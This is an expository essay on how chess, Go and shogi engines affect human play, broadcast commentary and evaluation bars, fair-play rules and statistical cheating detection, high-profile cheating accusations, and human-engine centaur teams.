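Home chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, while players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one before 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference in access to estimate how much practising against a computer improved play. Western and Soviet players had developed similarly before 1977. Western players then gained about 11 Elo points relative to Soviet players, and this gap disappeared after the computers reached both regions. Under the Elo formula, 11 points raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.500 to 0.516. The estimate covers all players in a region, including those who never owned a computer, so owners probably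 gained more.

The Soviet Union was also collapsing around the time its players got access to chess computers, which could also have affected their results. But the gains went to players who were weaker than the best computer on sale that year. This supports the researchers' explanation, because the effects of political upheaval would not depend on how a player compared with a computer. Players with few tournaments nearby also benefited more, as one would expect if computers were replacing scarce human opponents.

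Practising against computers also had a drawback. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to computers benefited less from an opponent's blunder than players without access. They argue that people who practise against a machine see fewer careless human mistakes and so get less practice at punishing them. The study ends in 2000, so it can't show how large this effect is for someone who trains with Stockfish today.

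### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In the studies discussed so far, players chose for themselves what to take from the engine, but in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues chose the lessons. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that accompanied particular plans. They kept the ones that another program could learn to use and that contained something missing from human games. For each pattern, or concept, they made puzzles from positions where it mattered.

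Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, first solved a set of puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
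|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one early puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its best square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to that same square. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the defence of Black's king. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it. On puzzles testing that concept, the grandmaster solved none of four before instruction and two of four afterward.

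Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though the fourth improved by only one puzzle. Because the final puzzles were new, the players could not have remembered the answers. But no comparison group solved both sets without instruction, so easier puzzles or practice could account for some of the gain.

The players' comments suggest one reason they did not improve more. In the final round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that familiar strategies still guided their decisions.

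### The skill that advice did not transfer

In the Korean data, a professional's move lowered the win probability by 3.5 points on average, compared with the engine's choice. An engine that made the moves itself would have closed that whole gap. Access to engines recovered about 0.28 points per move, and only in the opening. The gap is smaller in the opening than later in the game, so the share recovered there was larger than those two numbers suggest. Between moves 51 and 140, the professionals played no closer to the engine than they had before they had access to it. Even the grandmasters who had just studied AlphaZero's calculations missed more than half of the puzzles that followed.

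The advice was still worth having because it cost little, it replaced coaches and practice partners who were hard to find, and players who ignored it fell behind those who used it. But it gave players only a small part of the improvement they would have gotten by letting the engine play. That improvement is too small to explain why players kept choosing their own moves.

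## Engines in commentary

Players aren't allowed to use engines during a game, but spectators can use them freely. Most chess broadcasts show an evaluation bar beside the board, a strip divided between white and black according to who stands better. Someone who can't follow the moves can still see who is winning, sometimes before the players do.

### How a broadcast produces the bar

At top events, electronic boards send each move to the broadcaster's computer, which passes the new position to an engine, usually Stockfish. The engine returns an evaluation in centipawns. A bar drawn directly to that scale would mislead viewers, because losing three pawns' worth of advantage ruins an even game but hardly matters to a player who is ten pawns ahead. Lichess therefore converts the evaluation into a winning chance and draws its bars from that:

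Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

An even position gives a Win% of 50. If White is ahead by one pawn, or 100 centipawns, the exponential is 0.692, the fraction is 2/1.692 = 1.182, and Win% is 50 + 50 × 0.182 = 59.1, so White's part fills 59 percent of the bar. At +3.00 it fills 75 percent, and at +10.00 nearly 98 percent.

These percentages depend on who is playing. Lichess bases its curve on games between players rated around 2300, who often fail to win with an extra pawn. Stockfish's developers use a steeper curve. According to the forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, +1.00 on their scale means a 50 percent chance of winning, almost as large a chance of a draw and hardly any chance of losing. That is an expected score of about 75 percent, compared with 59 on Lichess. Both can be right, because Stockfish's figures describe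 games between engines, though a broadcast game between grandmasters may match neither curve. Eckl's *Engaging fans in “boring” sports* tells newcomers that an advantage of 2.00 is almost always winning, while the Lichess formula gives 68 percent.

### Accuracy scores and blunders

Lichess also uses Win% to grade moves. It compares the player's winning chances before and after the move:

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × (Win% before − Win% after)) − 3.1669

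A move that loses nothing scores 100. The two moves below each lose 300 centipawns, but the first costs White far more.

| Evaluation before and after | Win% before and after | Accuracy of the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to −3.00 | 50.0 to 24.9 | 31 |
| +10.00 to +7.00 | 97.5 to 92.9 | 81 |

The labels "inaccuracy", "mistake" and "blunder" come from the same comparison. The forum thread *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?* quotes the Lichess code that applies them when winning chances fall by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The thread treats 0.3 as 30 percentage points, but Lichess describes losing 300 centipawns in an even position as a major blunder, and the table shows that this lowers winning chances by only 25 percentage points. The labels make more sense if the code measures chances from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, like the bracket in the first formula. A blunder would then be a drop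 of 15 percentage points, or about 1.7 pawns from an even position.

Lichess scores a whole game by averaging two means of the move scores. The first gives more weight to moves from phases when Win% was swinging. The second is a harmonic mean, which a few bad moves pull down sharply. For example, scores of 100 and 31 have an ordinary average of 65.5 but a harmonic mean of about 47.

These scores depend on how hard the game was as well as how skilled the player is, though commentators often quote them as if they measured skill alone. A player whose opponent blunders early can score very high by making obvious moves. Sites also use different formulas. One player asked in *why is lichess vs chess.com accuracy in analysis different?* why the same game had scored 98 on Lichess and 74 on Chess.com.

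### Commentators with and without engines

At the 2013 world championship match, according to Anicker, the commentators chose to work without engines and told viewers they were offering "the human take". They worried that once the right move was on the screen, the whole broadcast would be about whether the players found it. But engines were already much stronger than the commentators, and many viewers had one running at home, so a grandmaster could spend minutes explaining a plan that those viewers already knew was losing.

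Anicker dates the usual compromise, showing the evaluation bar but hiding the engine's recommended moves, to the broadcast of the 2014 match. When the bar drops suddenly, the commentators know that a player has made a mistake and have to work out why. They usually look at the bar first and withdraw an opinion that conflicts with it. Anicker therefore thinks it is misleading to say that people do the commentary, and credits it to a hybrid he calls the "commentator-bar".

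Other broadcasters adopted the bar later. Hyperr recalls in *The evaluation bar in the Speed Chess Championship streams* that Chess.com introduced it to that event in 2020. The official broadcasts hid the engine's moves, which left commentators room to explain the game, but viewers could find the moves elsewhere. During the 2018 match between Carlsen and Caruana, many people followed a website by the Norwegian programmer Steinar Gunderson that showed Stockfish's best continuation as well as its evaluation, according to Wilkenfeld in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* (2019).

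### Who judges the moves

Anicker's account draws on 271 hours of transcribed commentary, about 2.2 million words, from eleven world championship matches and Candidates Tournaments between 2013 and 2024. For most events he chose four or five broadcasts at random. He used software to list the verbs commentators used with "engine" and "computer", and then read selected passages closely.

Commentators most often said that the engine or computer "says" something (158 instances). They also said that it "shows" (25), "suggests" (18), "thinks" (17), "likes" (16), "wants" (8) or "believes" (6) something. Anicker calls this clear evidence that they treat engines as agents with mental states, and he defends the habit as the easiest way to deal with a chess program. The counts are weaker evidence than he suggests, because people also talk about what a clock or a thermometer "says". The verbs that do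 imply a mind, "thinks", "likes", "wants" and "believes", appear 47 times, or about once every six hours. The true rate must be higher, because these counts leave out sentences about "Stockfish" or "it".

Anicker calls an engine a "weak agent" if people talk about its plans and opinions but don't use its evaluations to decide what counts as good play. It becomes a "strong agent" when the community accepts its evaluations of other players' moves. He argues that engines are now the only strong agents in chess when it comes to the objective quality of a move. He cites the grandmaster Vincent Keymer, who said that engines "cannot be corrected anymore by human players". When commentators praise a move the engine rates poorly, they may add that it is good "practically speaking" or "from a human point of view". Anicker found the first phrase 24 times and the second 5 times.

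He places this change in a sequence of four phases, which he offers as a way to compare chess with other fields:

| Phase | Period in chess | Whose judgment counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI too weak to be useful | Before the 1980s | People's |
| Hybridization | 1980s and 1990s | People's, with engines helping in analysis |
| Asymmetric complementarity | 1997 to about 2017 | Engines' and people's together |
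| AI superiority | Since about 2017 | Engines' |

In the third phase, engines already played better than people, but a strong player could still improve an engine's analysis. Anicker argues that in the fourth phase, which he dates from the arrival of AlphaZero, human interference can only make the analysis worse.

Anicker's own transcripts suggest that commentators gave up their authority earlier. In 2013, four years before AlphaZero, one of them told viewers that "you know what is right because of your super computers". The evaluation bar arrived a year later, while Stockfish still used hand-written rules. But a former title challenger recalled in 2024 that ten years earlier he would happily have used an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge against a supercomputer. He was no longer sure that he would add anything. His recollection fits Anicker's third phase, but it concerns whether experts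 could improve the analysis. Commentators could have deferred to engine evaluations well before experts became unable to correct them, and only games or analysis could show when experts reached that point.

The transcripts are good evidence of how commentators at the biggest events talk and how they treat the evaluation bar. They are weaker evidence about players and coaches, who may defer to engines more or less in private. Anicker also has no commentary from before 2013 for comparison, and he doesn't count how often commentators accepted or disputed the engine each year. The case for a change around 2017 therefore rests on his reading of particular passages. "Practically speaking" is weak evidence too, since players talked about practical chances long before they had engines. The phrase can also express a judgment that the evaluation leaves out, because people score better from some positions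 that Stockfish rates as equal than from others.

Even if Anicker is right about all of this, engines gained authority only over how moves are judged. When Gukesh offered the losing queen trade in Geneva, everyone watching with an engine could see the mistake, but he still had to play on from it. Commentators rarely overrule the evaluation bar, which gives the engine more authority than an advisor normally has. But the players still choose and make every move, so nobody has delegated anything to the engine.

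### Go and shogi

Go commentators kept their authority longer than chess commentators. Chess fans in 2013 could use engines to correct commentators from home, but when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, the public had no Go program strong enough to check its moves. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players rarely go so early. The English-language commentators, including the professional Michael Redmond, at first suspected a mistake, but the move became the most admired of the match.

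Since Leela Zero and KataGo became free to download, Go broadcasts have commonly shown the engine's win probability for each player, sometimes with the expected lead in points. Korean commentators call the engine's recommended move the "blue spot", after its color in analysis software, and remark on whether a player finds it. They discuss the engine's choice more openly than commentators on the usual chess broadcast.

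Shogi viewers also see engine evaluations. The Japanese streaming service Abema shows a winning percentage for each player and the engine's leading candidate moves. Many shogi engines score the position as Stockfish does, so the broadcaster converts the score to a percentage. In both Go and shogi, the percentage can make the result look more certain than it is, because a winning position may require several exact moves from a tired player. In October 2023, Takuya Nagase was at 99 percent on Abema's display when he missed a win against Sota Fujii. Fujii won the game, and with it the only one of shogi's eight major titles he did not already hold.

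In another game, part of a title match in June 2020, Fujii played a defensive silver move that the engine Suisho did not rank among its top five after examining 400 million positions. After 600 million, Suisho ranked it first. Japanese fans celebrated the move as one that surpassed AI, but they relied on the engine's longer search to know how good it was.

### Complaints about the bar

Wilkenfeld argues that computers have flattened chess by adding to players' understanding at the expense of creativity and mystery. He is writing mostly about play, but viewers make a similar complaint about the evaluation bar. One viewer, Hyperr, complained of glancing at it after every move instead of trying to get a feel for the position.

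The way engines evaluate positions explains part of this complaint. An evaluation assumes that the player will find the best move, so, as Lichess points out, a good move can't raise a player's winning chances. Apart from small changes as the engine searches deeper, the evaluation bar moves only when someone makes a mistake. It stays still whether a player finds the only move that saves a difficult position or makes an obvious recapture. A viewer who follows only the bar will see every mistake but miss most of the achievements. The bar also encourages viewers to criticize Carlsen for missing a move that they could neither have found nor explained.

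Defenders of the bar reply that it lets far more people follow elite chess. Before live video, most of the small chess public studied important games weeks later in magazines, and Anicker notes that only fairly strong players could follow a game from a printed list of moves. Gunderson told Wilkenfeld that chess works on Norwegian television because of Carlsen and the computer analysis: "Without the computer analysis, the drama wouldn't be there in the same way." Eckl makes the same case for casual viewers, though he also credits the second board on which commentators now play out possible continuations. Broadcasters introduced these changes together, and online chess boomed during the pandemic anyway, so nobody can say how many viewers the bar itself brought in.

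The argument over the evaluation bar resumed during the 2024 Candidates. In *The Great Eval Bar Debate*, the blogger saychessclassical saw the bar as a sign of a broader change in commentary style. At the 2018 Candidates, the site Chess24 had let Peter Svidler and Jan Gustafsson analyze slowly, at about the pace of the games. Chess.com, which had since merged with Chess24, preferred fast announcing built around swings in the bar, the players' faces and frequent advertisements. The blogger's view seems fair, because a broadcaster can show the bar and still give its experts time to explain a position.

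Some newer displays try to show how hard a move is to find. For the 2024 title match, the developers of Leela Chess Zero ran a site that gave separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The site also estimated how likely the players were to choose each move (LCZero, 2024). The official broadcast from Geneva also has a move predictor, winning-chance estimates and graphics of how the players use their time, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). A reliable predictor could show viewers that few people would have found a saving move, even though the evaluation bar stayed still when it was played.

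## Keeping engines out of human games: rules and cheating detection

FIDE, the large chess sites and the professional Go associations all forbid players to consult an engine during a game, which is partly why engines have stayed advisors. The ban covers advice as well as delegation, so a player who looks up a single move but makes the final decision alone has still cheated. Only a few kinds of event, such as correspondence chess, allow engine help.

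### What the rules forbid

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) define cheating as the deliberate use of an electronic device, or any other source of information or advice, during a game, and treat an attempt the same as a success. Carrying a phone, watch or smart glasses into the playing hall breaks a separate rule even if the player never uses them, and so does refusing a search. The notice *Fair Play Measures World Amateur 2025* (2025) told players that officials might scan them after a game and ask them to take off their shoes, and that they could not use the toilet before the check. Organizers of elite tournaments also often delay the online broadcast so that nobody outside the hall can see the current position.

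An arbiter can declare a game forfeited on the spot. FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission can impose longer penalties, including worldwide bans and the loss of titles. In October 2024 the organizers of the Spanish team championship expelled the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko after linking him to a phone hidden in a toilet. According to FIDE, its appeal chamber confirmed his guilt, revoked his grandmaster title and banned him for three years, with one year suspended. The active part of the ban ended on October 18, 2026.

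Online sites cannot search players, so they rely on their terms of service. World Chess' *Fair Play Policy* bans help from computers and people, and lets the site close an account without providing evidence. Chess.com, the largest site, also closes accounts, but gives some players a second chance on a new one. Korley's *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process* announced that the site would publicly mark the closed accounts of titled players who cheat in a prize event, or who cheat again after a second chance. Chess.com had previously handled most such cases privately.

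Go has no worldwide professional body like FIDE, so each national association sets its own penalties. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association suspended Kim Eun-ji, a 13-year-old professional, for one year after she admitted using AI in an online tournament game. She returned to competition and became one of the strongest women in Go. The Chinese Weiqi Association was much harsher with Qin Siyue, who used an AI program on a phone at the national championship in December 2024. It revoked her professional rank and banned her for eight years. Kim's age may explain some of the difference.

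### How Regan's test works

Unless officials find physical evidence, such as a phone, they have only the moves to go on, and a good move looks the same whether a person or an engine found it. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, developed the only statistical method that FIDE has approved for judging the moves. It estimates how often an honest player with the same rating would have agreed with the engine in the same positions.

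An engine first evaluates the available moves in each position. A model then estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each one. In the version that Regan and Guy Haworth published in 2011, the estimate depends on δ, the number of pawns by which a move is worse than the engine's first choice. If p₀ is the probability of the first choice, the probability of any other move is

p = p₀^L, where L = exp((δ/s)^c)

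The values of s and c come from games by players at each rating. A smaller s means the player is more sensitive to small differences between moves. The probabilities in a position must add up to 1, which determines p₀.

Suppose a position has three reasonable moves and c is 0.5. The table gives the probabilities for two invented players, rounded to whole percentages.

| Move | Pawns worse than the best move | Stronger player, s = 0.10 | Weaker player, s = 0.20 |
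|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 65% | 57% |
| B | 0.10 | 31% | 32% |
| C | 0.40 | 4% | 10% |

Even the stronger player picks A, the engine's first choice, only about two-thirds of the time, because B is nearly as good. If B and C both lost a piece, the model would predict that almost everyone finds A. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, call such positions "forcing".

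Adding up the probabilities of the first choice over all the positions gives E, the expected number of matches. If M is the number of matches the player actually made, then

z = (M − E) / σ, where σ = √(Σ p₀(1 − p₀))

Here σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference between M and E, and z is the player's surplus divided by σ.

Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, explains that a player rated 2100 should match Stockfish on about 50 moves out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. Matching 60 moves gives a z-score of 2, which an honest player reaches about once in 44 tries. Matching 240 moves out of 400, the same 60 percent, gives a z-score of 4, because the expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is only 10. An honest player reaches that about once in 32,000 tries, since luck tends to even out over a longer record.

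The positions can change this result a lot. Suppose those 400 positions were more forcing than usual, and the model predicted 55 percent agreement. Then E is 220, σ is 9.9, and the same 240 matches give a z of only 2. According to Regan, the full test usually clears the player of much of the suspicion in this way, because the moves were easier to find than they had seemed.

The real test has three parts, which count the player's matches with the engine's first choice, count moves that the engine rates equal to that choice, and measure the average size of the player's errors. Regan combines the three results into a single z-score. Because moves from the same game are not fully independent, Regan and colleagues use real games to adjust their margins of error.

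The full test takes hours of computing per game, so Regan first runs a quick screening that compares players with broad averages for their rating. It converts every result to a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, like the number of heads in 100 coin flips. Arbiters can use these scores to decide whom to watch or which complaints to pursue, but Regan insists that only the full test can support a judgment. In 2023, for example, a player rated in the 1400s received a screening score of 75, five standard deviations above average, while winning only 4 points out of 9. On a bell curve, a score that high would occur about once in 3.5 million results, but there were only roughly 100,000 that year. The quick formula probably produces extreme scores more often than a bell curve would, though the player may have had help.

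Legal preparation also complicates detection. The screening normally skips the first eight moves, but elite players often prepare more deeply, and remembered moves can raise a player's agreement with the engine without any cheating. Regan can start the count later, but only if someone notices that the player was still in a prepared line.

### From a high score to a verdict

If a federation flagged every in-person player with a z-score above 3, most of those players would probably be innocent. An honest player exceeds 3 only about once in 740 tries, but a federation tests many players, and nearly all of them are honest. Regan puts the rate of cheating at between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 in person, and at about 2 percent online. Among 100,000 in-person players, the lower estimate means 10 cheats, while a threshold of 3 flags about 135 innocent people. Even if the test catches all 10 cheats,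 only about 7 percent of the players it flags are guilty.

The table repeats this calculation for other thresholds. It assumes that every cheat scores above the threshold, so the percentages are best cases.

| Threshold | Innocent players flagged per 100,000 | Flagged players who cheated, in person | Flagged players who cheated, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2.5 | 621 | 2% | 77% |
| z = 3 | 135 | 7% | 94% |
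| z = 4.25 | 1.1 | 90% | 99.9% |
| z = 4.5 | 0.3 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| z = 5 | 0.03 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The same score is therefore much stronger evidence online, where more people cheat. FIDE once used a single threshold of 4.25, set in its *Annex 7.8.2*. By this calculation, about one in ten players flagged in person at that threshold would have been innocent. The 2024 regulations keep 4.25 for online games but require 5.00 in person. When statistics are the only evidence, FIDE wants 99 to 99.9 percent confidence, which it considers enough to meet the standard of proof at the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

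With 100,000 honest results a year, a threshold of 4.25 would flag about one innocent player annually, and 5.00 about one every 35 years. Both estimates assume that the bell curve stays accurate far from its center, which is hard to check because such extreme scores are rare. The share of flagged players who cheated also falls if many cheats score below the threshold. If only one in ten in-person cheats exceeds 5.00, that share drops from 99.7 to 97 percent, below FIDE's target range.

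Errors are especially serious because FIDE presumes that a player whose score is above the threshold cheated, and the player has to show otherwise. Someone who had no help may have little to offer except a denial and an explanation of the moves.

FIDE also accepts a score of 2.50 or more as support for other evidence. This threshold can be much lower than the table suggests because the other evidence raises the starting odds of cheating. If a player caught with a hidden phone is already as likely as not to have cheated, a score above 2.50 raises the probability to about 99 percent, again assuming that all cheats reach that score. Seeming to play too well for one's rating does not count as other evidence, and FIDE treats a complaint based only on that as manifestly unfounded.

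### Delegation in disguise

Someone who cheats by copying an engine's moves plays the same role as Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones, but hides from the opponent that the engine is choosing the moves. Such cheating shows that some people want to delegate their play in human events to an engine, and the number of accounts that sites close for cheating gives a rough idea of how many.

Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for fair play violations in June 2026, including 18 belonging to titled players (*Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*, 2026). It had closed 163,856 in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026). Both figures are higher than in early 2025, when the site closed about 105,000 accounts a month. Some of the growth comes from having more users, but the share of active users whose accounts were closed also rose. *Fair Play Update* (2026) puts it at 0.52 percent for January,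 compared with the 0.3 percent TarjeiJS reported in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* (2025). Cheating may have become more common, or the site may have become better at finding it.

The number of closed accounts is an imperfect count of cheaters. Some cheaters go unnoticed, some people open several accounts, and some closed accounts may belong to honest players. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the site reviewed about 28,000 appeals in the first three months of 2025 and granted 0.2 percent of them, or roughly 56. The low rate could mean that the site makes few mistakes, but Chess.com was reviewing its own decisions and may have missed some.

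People cheat at online chess even when there is no money to win. In September 2025 Chess.com made its monitoring software, Proctor, mandatory for everyone in its prize events, and its *Fair Play Update* (2025) for that November reports significantly fewer instances of cheating in those events since then. The site still closed the accounts of 16 titled players that month, but nearly all of those cases came from ordinary games with no prize. Most of the other players whose accounts it closes each month probably had no money at stake either, and could gain only rating points and the satisfaction of appearing to win.

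Players who secretly use an engine benefit only if other people think a human found the moves. If they admitted that Stockfish had played the game, they would lose any prize, rating or reputation they gained from it. The demand for this kind of cheating therefore depends on other people valuing human play, and it gives little reason to expect demand for tournaments in which everyone openly lets an engine choose the moves.

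The closure figures also don't show how many people would let an engine play for them if it were allowed. About one active account in 190 was closed in January, and even Regan's estimate for online cheating is only one player in 50. Engines are free, so most people who play online could cheat and apparently don't. Some are afraid of losing their accounts and others would see no point in a game they weren't playing, but we can't tell from the figures how many are in each group.

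### The cost of false accusations

Engines also made it easy to suspect honest players, because anyone can now compare a grandmaster's moves with Stockfish's. Some of the worst harm has come from officials acting too early. In October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Hiroyuki Miura just before he was to challenge for the Ryuo, one of shogi's most important titles. Colleagues had pointed to his absences from the board and how often his moves matched an engine's. That December an independent panel found no evidence of cheating, but another player had already taken Miura's place in the match. The association's president resigned.

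The most famous cheating accusation in chess began at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis in September 2022. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann and withdrew from the tournament the next day. He later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he had admitted. Niemann acknowledged cheating in online games when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. Regan examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found no sign of cheating.

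Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Hikaru Nakamura and others for defamation, demanding $100 million. A judge dismissed part of the case in June 2023, and the parties later settled, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*. 404 Media's *Chess Cheating Saga Ends* reports that Niemann dropped the lawsuit and Chess.com let him return to the site. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Huge chess scandal ends with begrudging agreement*, Carlsen acknowledged Chess.com's finding that there was "no determinative evidence" that Niemann had cheated in their game, and agreed to play him again.

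FIDE had meanwhile charged Carlsen with making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation, among other offenses. The commission paused its proceedings for six months while the lawsuit was pending, according to FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*. TarjeiJS reported in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that it eventually cleared Carlsen on three of four counts and fined him €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason. The two men now enter the same events, and Carlsen beat Niemann 1½–½ at the 2026 Esports World Cup in Paris, according to DAZN (2026). Nobody has produced evidence that Niemann cheated in St. Louis, but he has remained under suspicion for four years.

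The Chinese Weiqi Association dealt more strictly with a similar accusation in Go. In December 2022, Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jinseo in the semifinal of the Chunlan Cup, an international tournament, and another professional, Yang Dingxin, publicly suggested that Li had used AI. The association found no evidence against Li and suspended Yang for six months.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik accused many more people. From 2023 he posted statistics on players in Titled Tuesday, a weekly online event on Chess.com that he called "Cheating Tuesdays". He pointed to long winning streaks, high accuracy scores and strong tournament results, and often told readers to draw their own conclusions. His targets included Nakamura, the Czech grandmaster David Navara and the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, a popular teacher and streamer.

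A long winning streak is weak evidence of cheating when a player has thousands of games to search through. A player rated 500 points above the opposition scores about 95 percent under the Elo formula. Ignoring draws, the probability of winning the next 45 games is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 percent. In a thousand games, such a player should have about five winning streaks at least that long. A critic who shows only the streak can make a normal result look almost impossible.

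For FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the Fair Play Commission asked several experts to examine the claims. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Nakamura or Naroditsky. David Smerdon, an economist and grandmaster, applied Kramnik's own criteria to the site's top 50 blitz players and concluded that their streaks were consistent with chance. The experts also objected to using accuracy scores and performance ratings as proof of misconduct. Kramnik replied that he had published accurate figures, had only asked for an investigation and was not responsible for the conclusions other people drew from them.

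Navara told FIDE that the accusations had caused panic attacks and trouble sleeping, and that his rating had quickly fallen by 68 points. Naroditsky said in his last livestream that "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions". He died in October 2025, aged 29. The toxicology report attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat after an accidental overdose (Brown, 2026, *Chess federation suspends former world champion*). The Fair Play Commission told the disciplinary panel that the accusations had affected him significantly, but did not claim they had caused his death.

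In July 2026 the panel banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. A majority held that an unjustified accusation can break the rules even if nobody shows that it is false. It also held that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results can amount to an accusation, even if the accuser never says outright that they cheated. The chairman dissented on some charges, arguing that the rule on unjustified accusations applied only within tournaments and that Kramnik had wanted to prompt investigations, not to hurt anyone.

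The panel did not decide whether Kramnik's statistical method works, because he had not disclosed it fully. According to FIDE, the case concerned how he made his allegations and their effect on other players. FIDE wants people to report suspicions confidentially, and the panel noted that those who run detection systems do not publish results about named individuals. Confidentiality protects honest players who happen to score high, but it also prevents outsiders from checking most decisions. Someone who already distrusts FIDE or Chess.com therefore has little reason to be reassured when either organization clears a player.

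Kramnik denies wrongdoing and has taken the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The court scheduled a hearing for December 4, 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

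## Human-engine teams during the game

Freestyle tournaments and correspondence chess let players consult engines during the game. The engine is still an advisor, but the player can ask about every move and doesn't have to remember its advice. If people could improve on a superhuman engine's play, that would be a good reason to keep them in charge. Chess players have tested this since 1998, first in matches between grandmasters and later in open tournaments where human-engine teams also played against engines on their own.

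### Kasparov's match and the freestyle tournaments

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov started "Advanced Chess", in which people and computers played as partners. He wanted "to create the highest level of chess ever played" (Kasparov, 2010, *The Chess Master and the Computer*). In June 1998 he played six games of it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess shortly before, so the engines seem to have removed most of Kasparov's advantage, probably by protecting Topalov from tactical mistakes.

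León held more of these matches until 2002. Both players were always grandmasters with engine help, so the results could not show whether a grandmaster with an engine was stronger than the engine alone.

The eight PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments, played online between 2005 and 2008, were a better test. They are unrelated to Carlsen's later Freestyle Chess events. The rules allowed any help, so the entrants included engines playing alone, grandmasters with engines, and groups of amateurs with several computers. Players call a human-engine team a centaur.

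Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, entered the first tournament in June 2005. The version without human help scored 3½ out of 8, the version with a human operator scored 4, and neither reached the quarterfinals. The same month, Hydra beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, 5½–½. Operator mistakes and program faults partly explain its poor online results, but its online opponents also had engines, while Adams played without one.

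Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament under the name ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, which is ordinary club level. They used three computers, none unusual for the time. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½–1½. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly on the team, which he denied.

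Kasparov later stated the result as a general rule. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* quotes him as saying that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and even to "a strong human + machine + inferior process".

One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule, especially since three of the four games in the final were draws and a single win decided the match. The claim about strong humans has somewhat better evidence. Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues, cited in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025), compared the same people's results in ordinary tournaments and as centaurs and found no relation between the two. The amateurs still knew a good deal about chess. They knew a few openings and their engines extremely well, but their ratings did not measure that knowledge.

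### What the humans did

The amateurs relied heavily on their openings in their win against Dobrov. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Stephen explains that Dobrov had been ready for their main line in an earlier game, so they switched to one Stephen had tried in hundreds of games on the server. Their sixteenth move came from a correspondence game he had found several months before. By then they had more time than they started with, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov had used some of his.

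Once they were out of their preparation, the two men picked a few candidate moves, usually no more than three, based on their own experience or agreement among the engines. Each analyzed different lines, and they then compared the evaluations of the most promising ones from their two main engines, Shredder and Fritz. They did not always follow the engines. On move 23 nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but they moved the queen because they thought it would force Dobrov to put his own queen on a worse square. Four moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position as slightly better. By move 34 almost any engine would show that he was losing.

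The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote about centaurs in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, describes the human's job as settling disagreements between programs. One engine might be better in closed endgames and another in defense, and a person who knew this could side with the right one. The person could also give the engines more time on the moves they disagreed about. Players in a large freestyle tournament in 2014 still chose engines for their particular strengths, using Stockfish for its depth of calculation, Houdini for its balanced judgment and Komodo for endgames.

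A person can also direct the search. An engine spends little time on moves that look bad early, so it may take very long to find a good move whose benefits come late. The person can play such a move on the analysis board and have the engine search from the resulting position.

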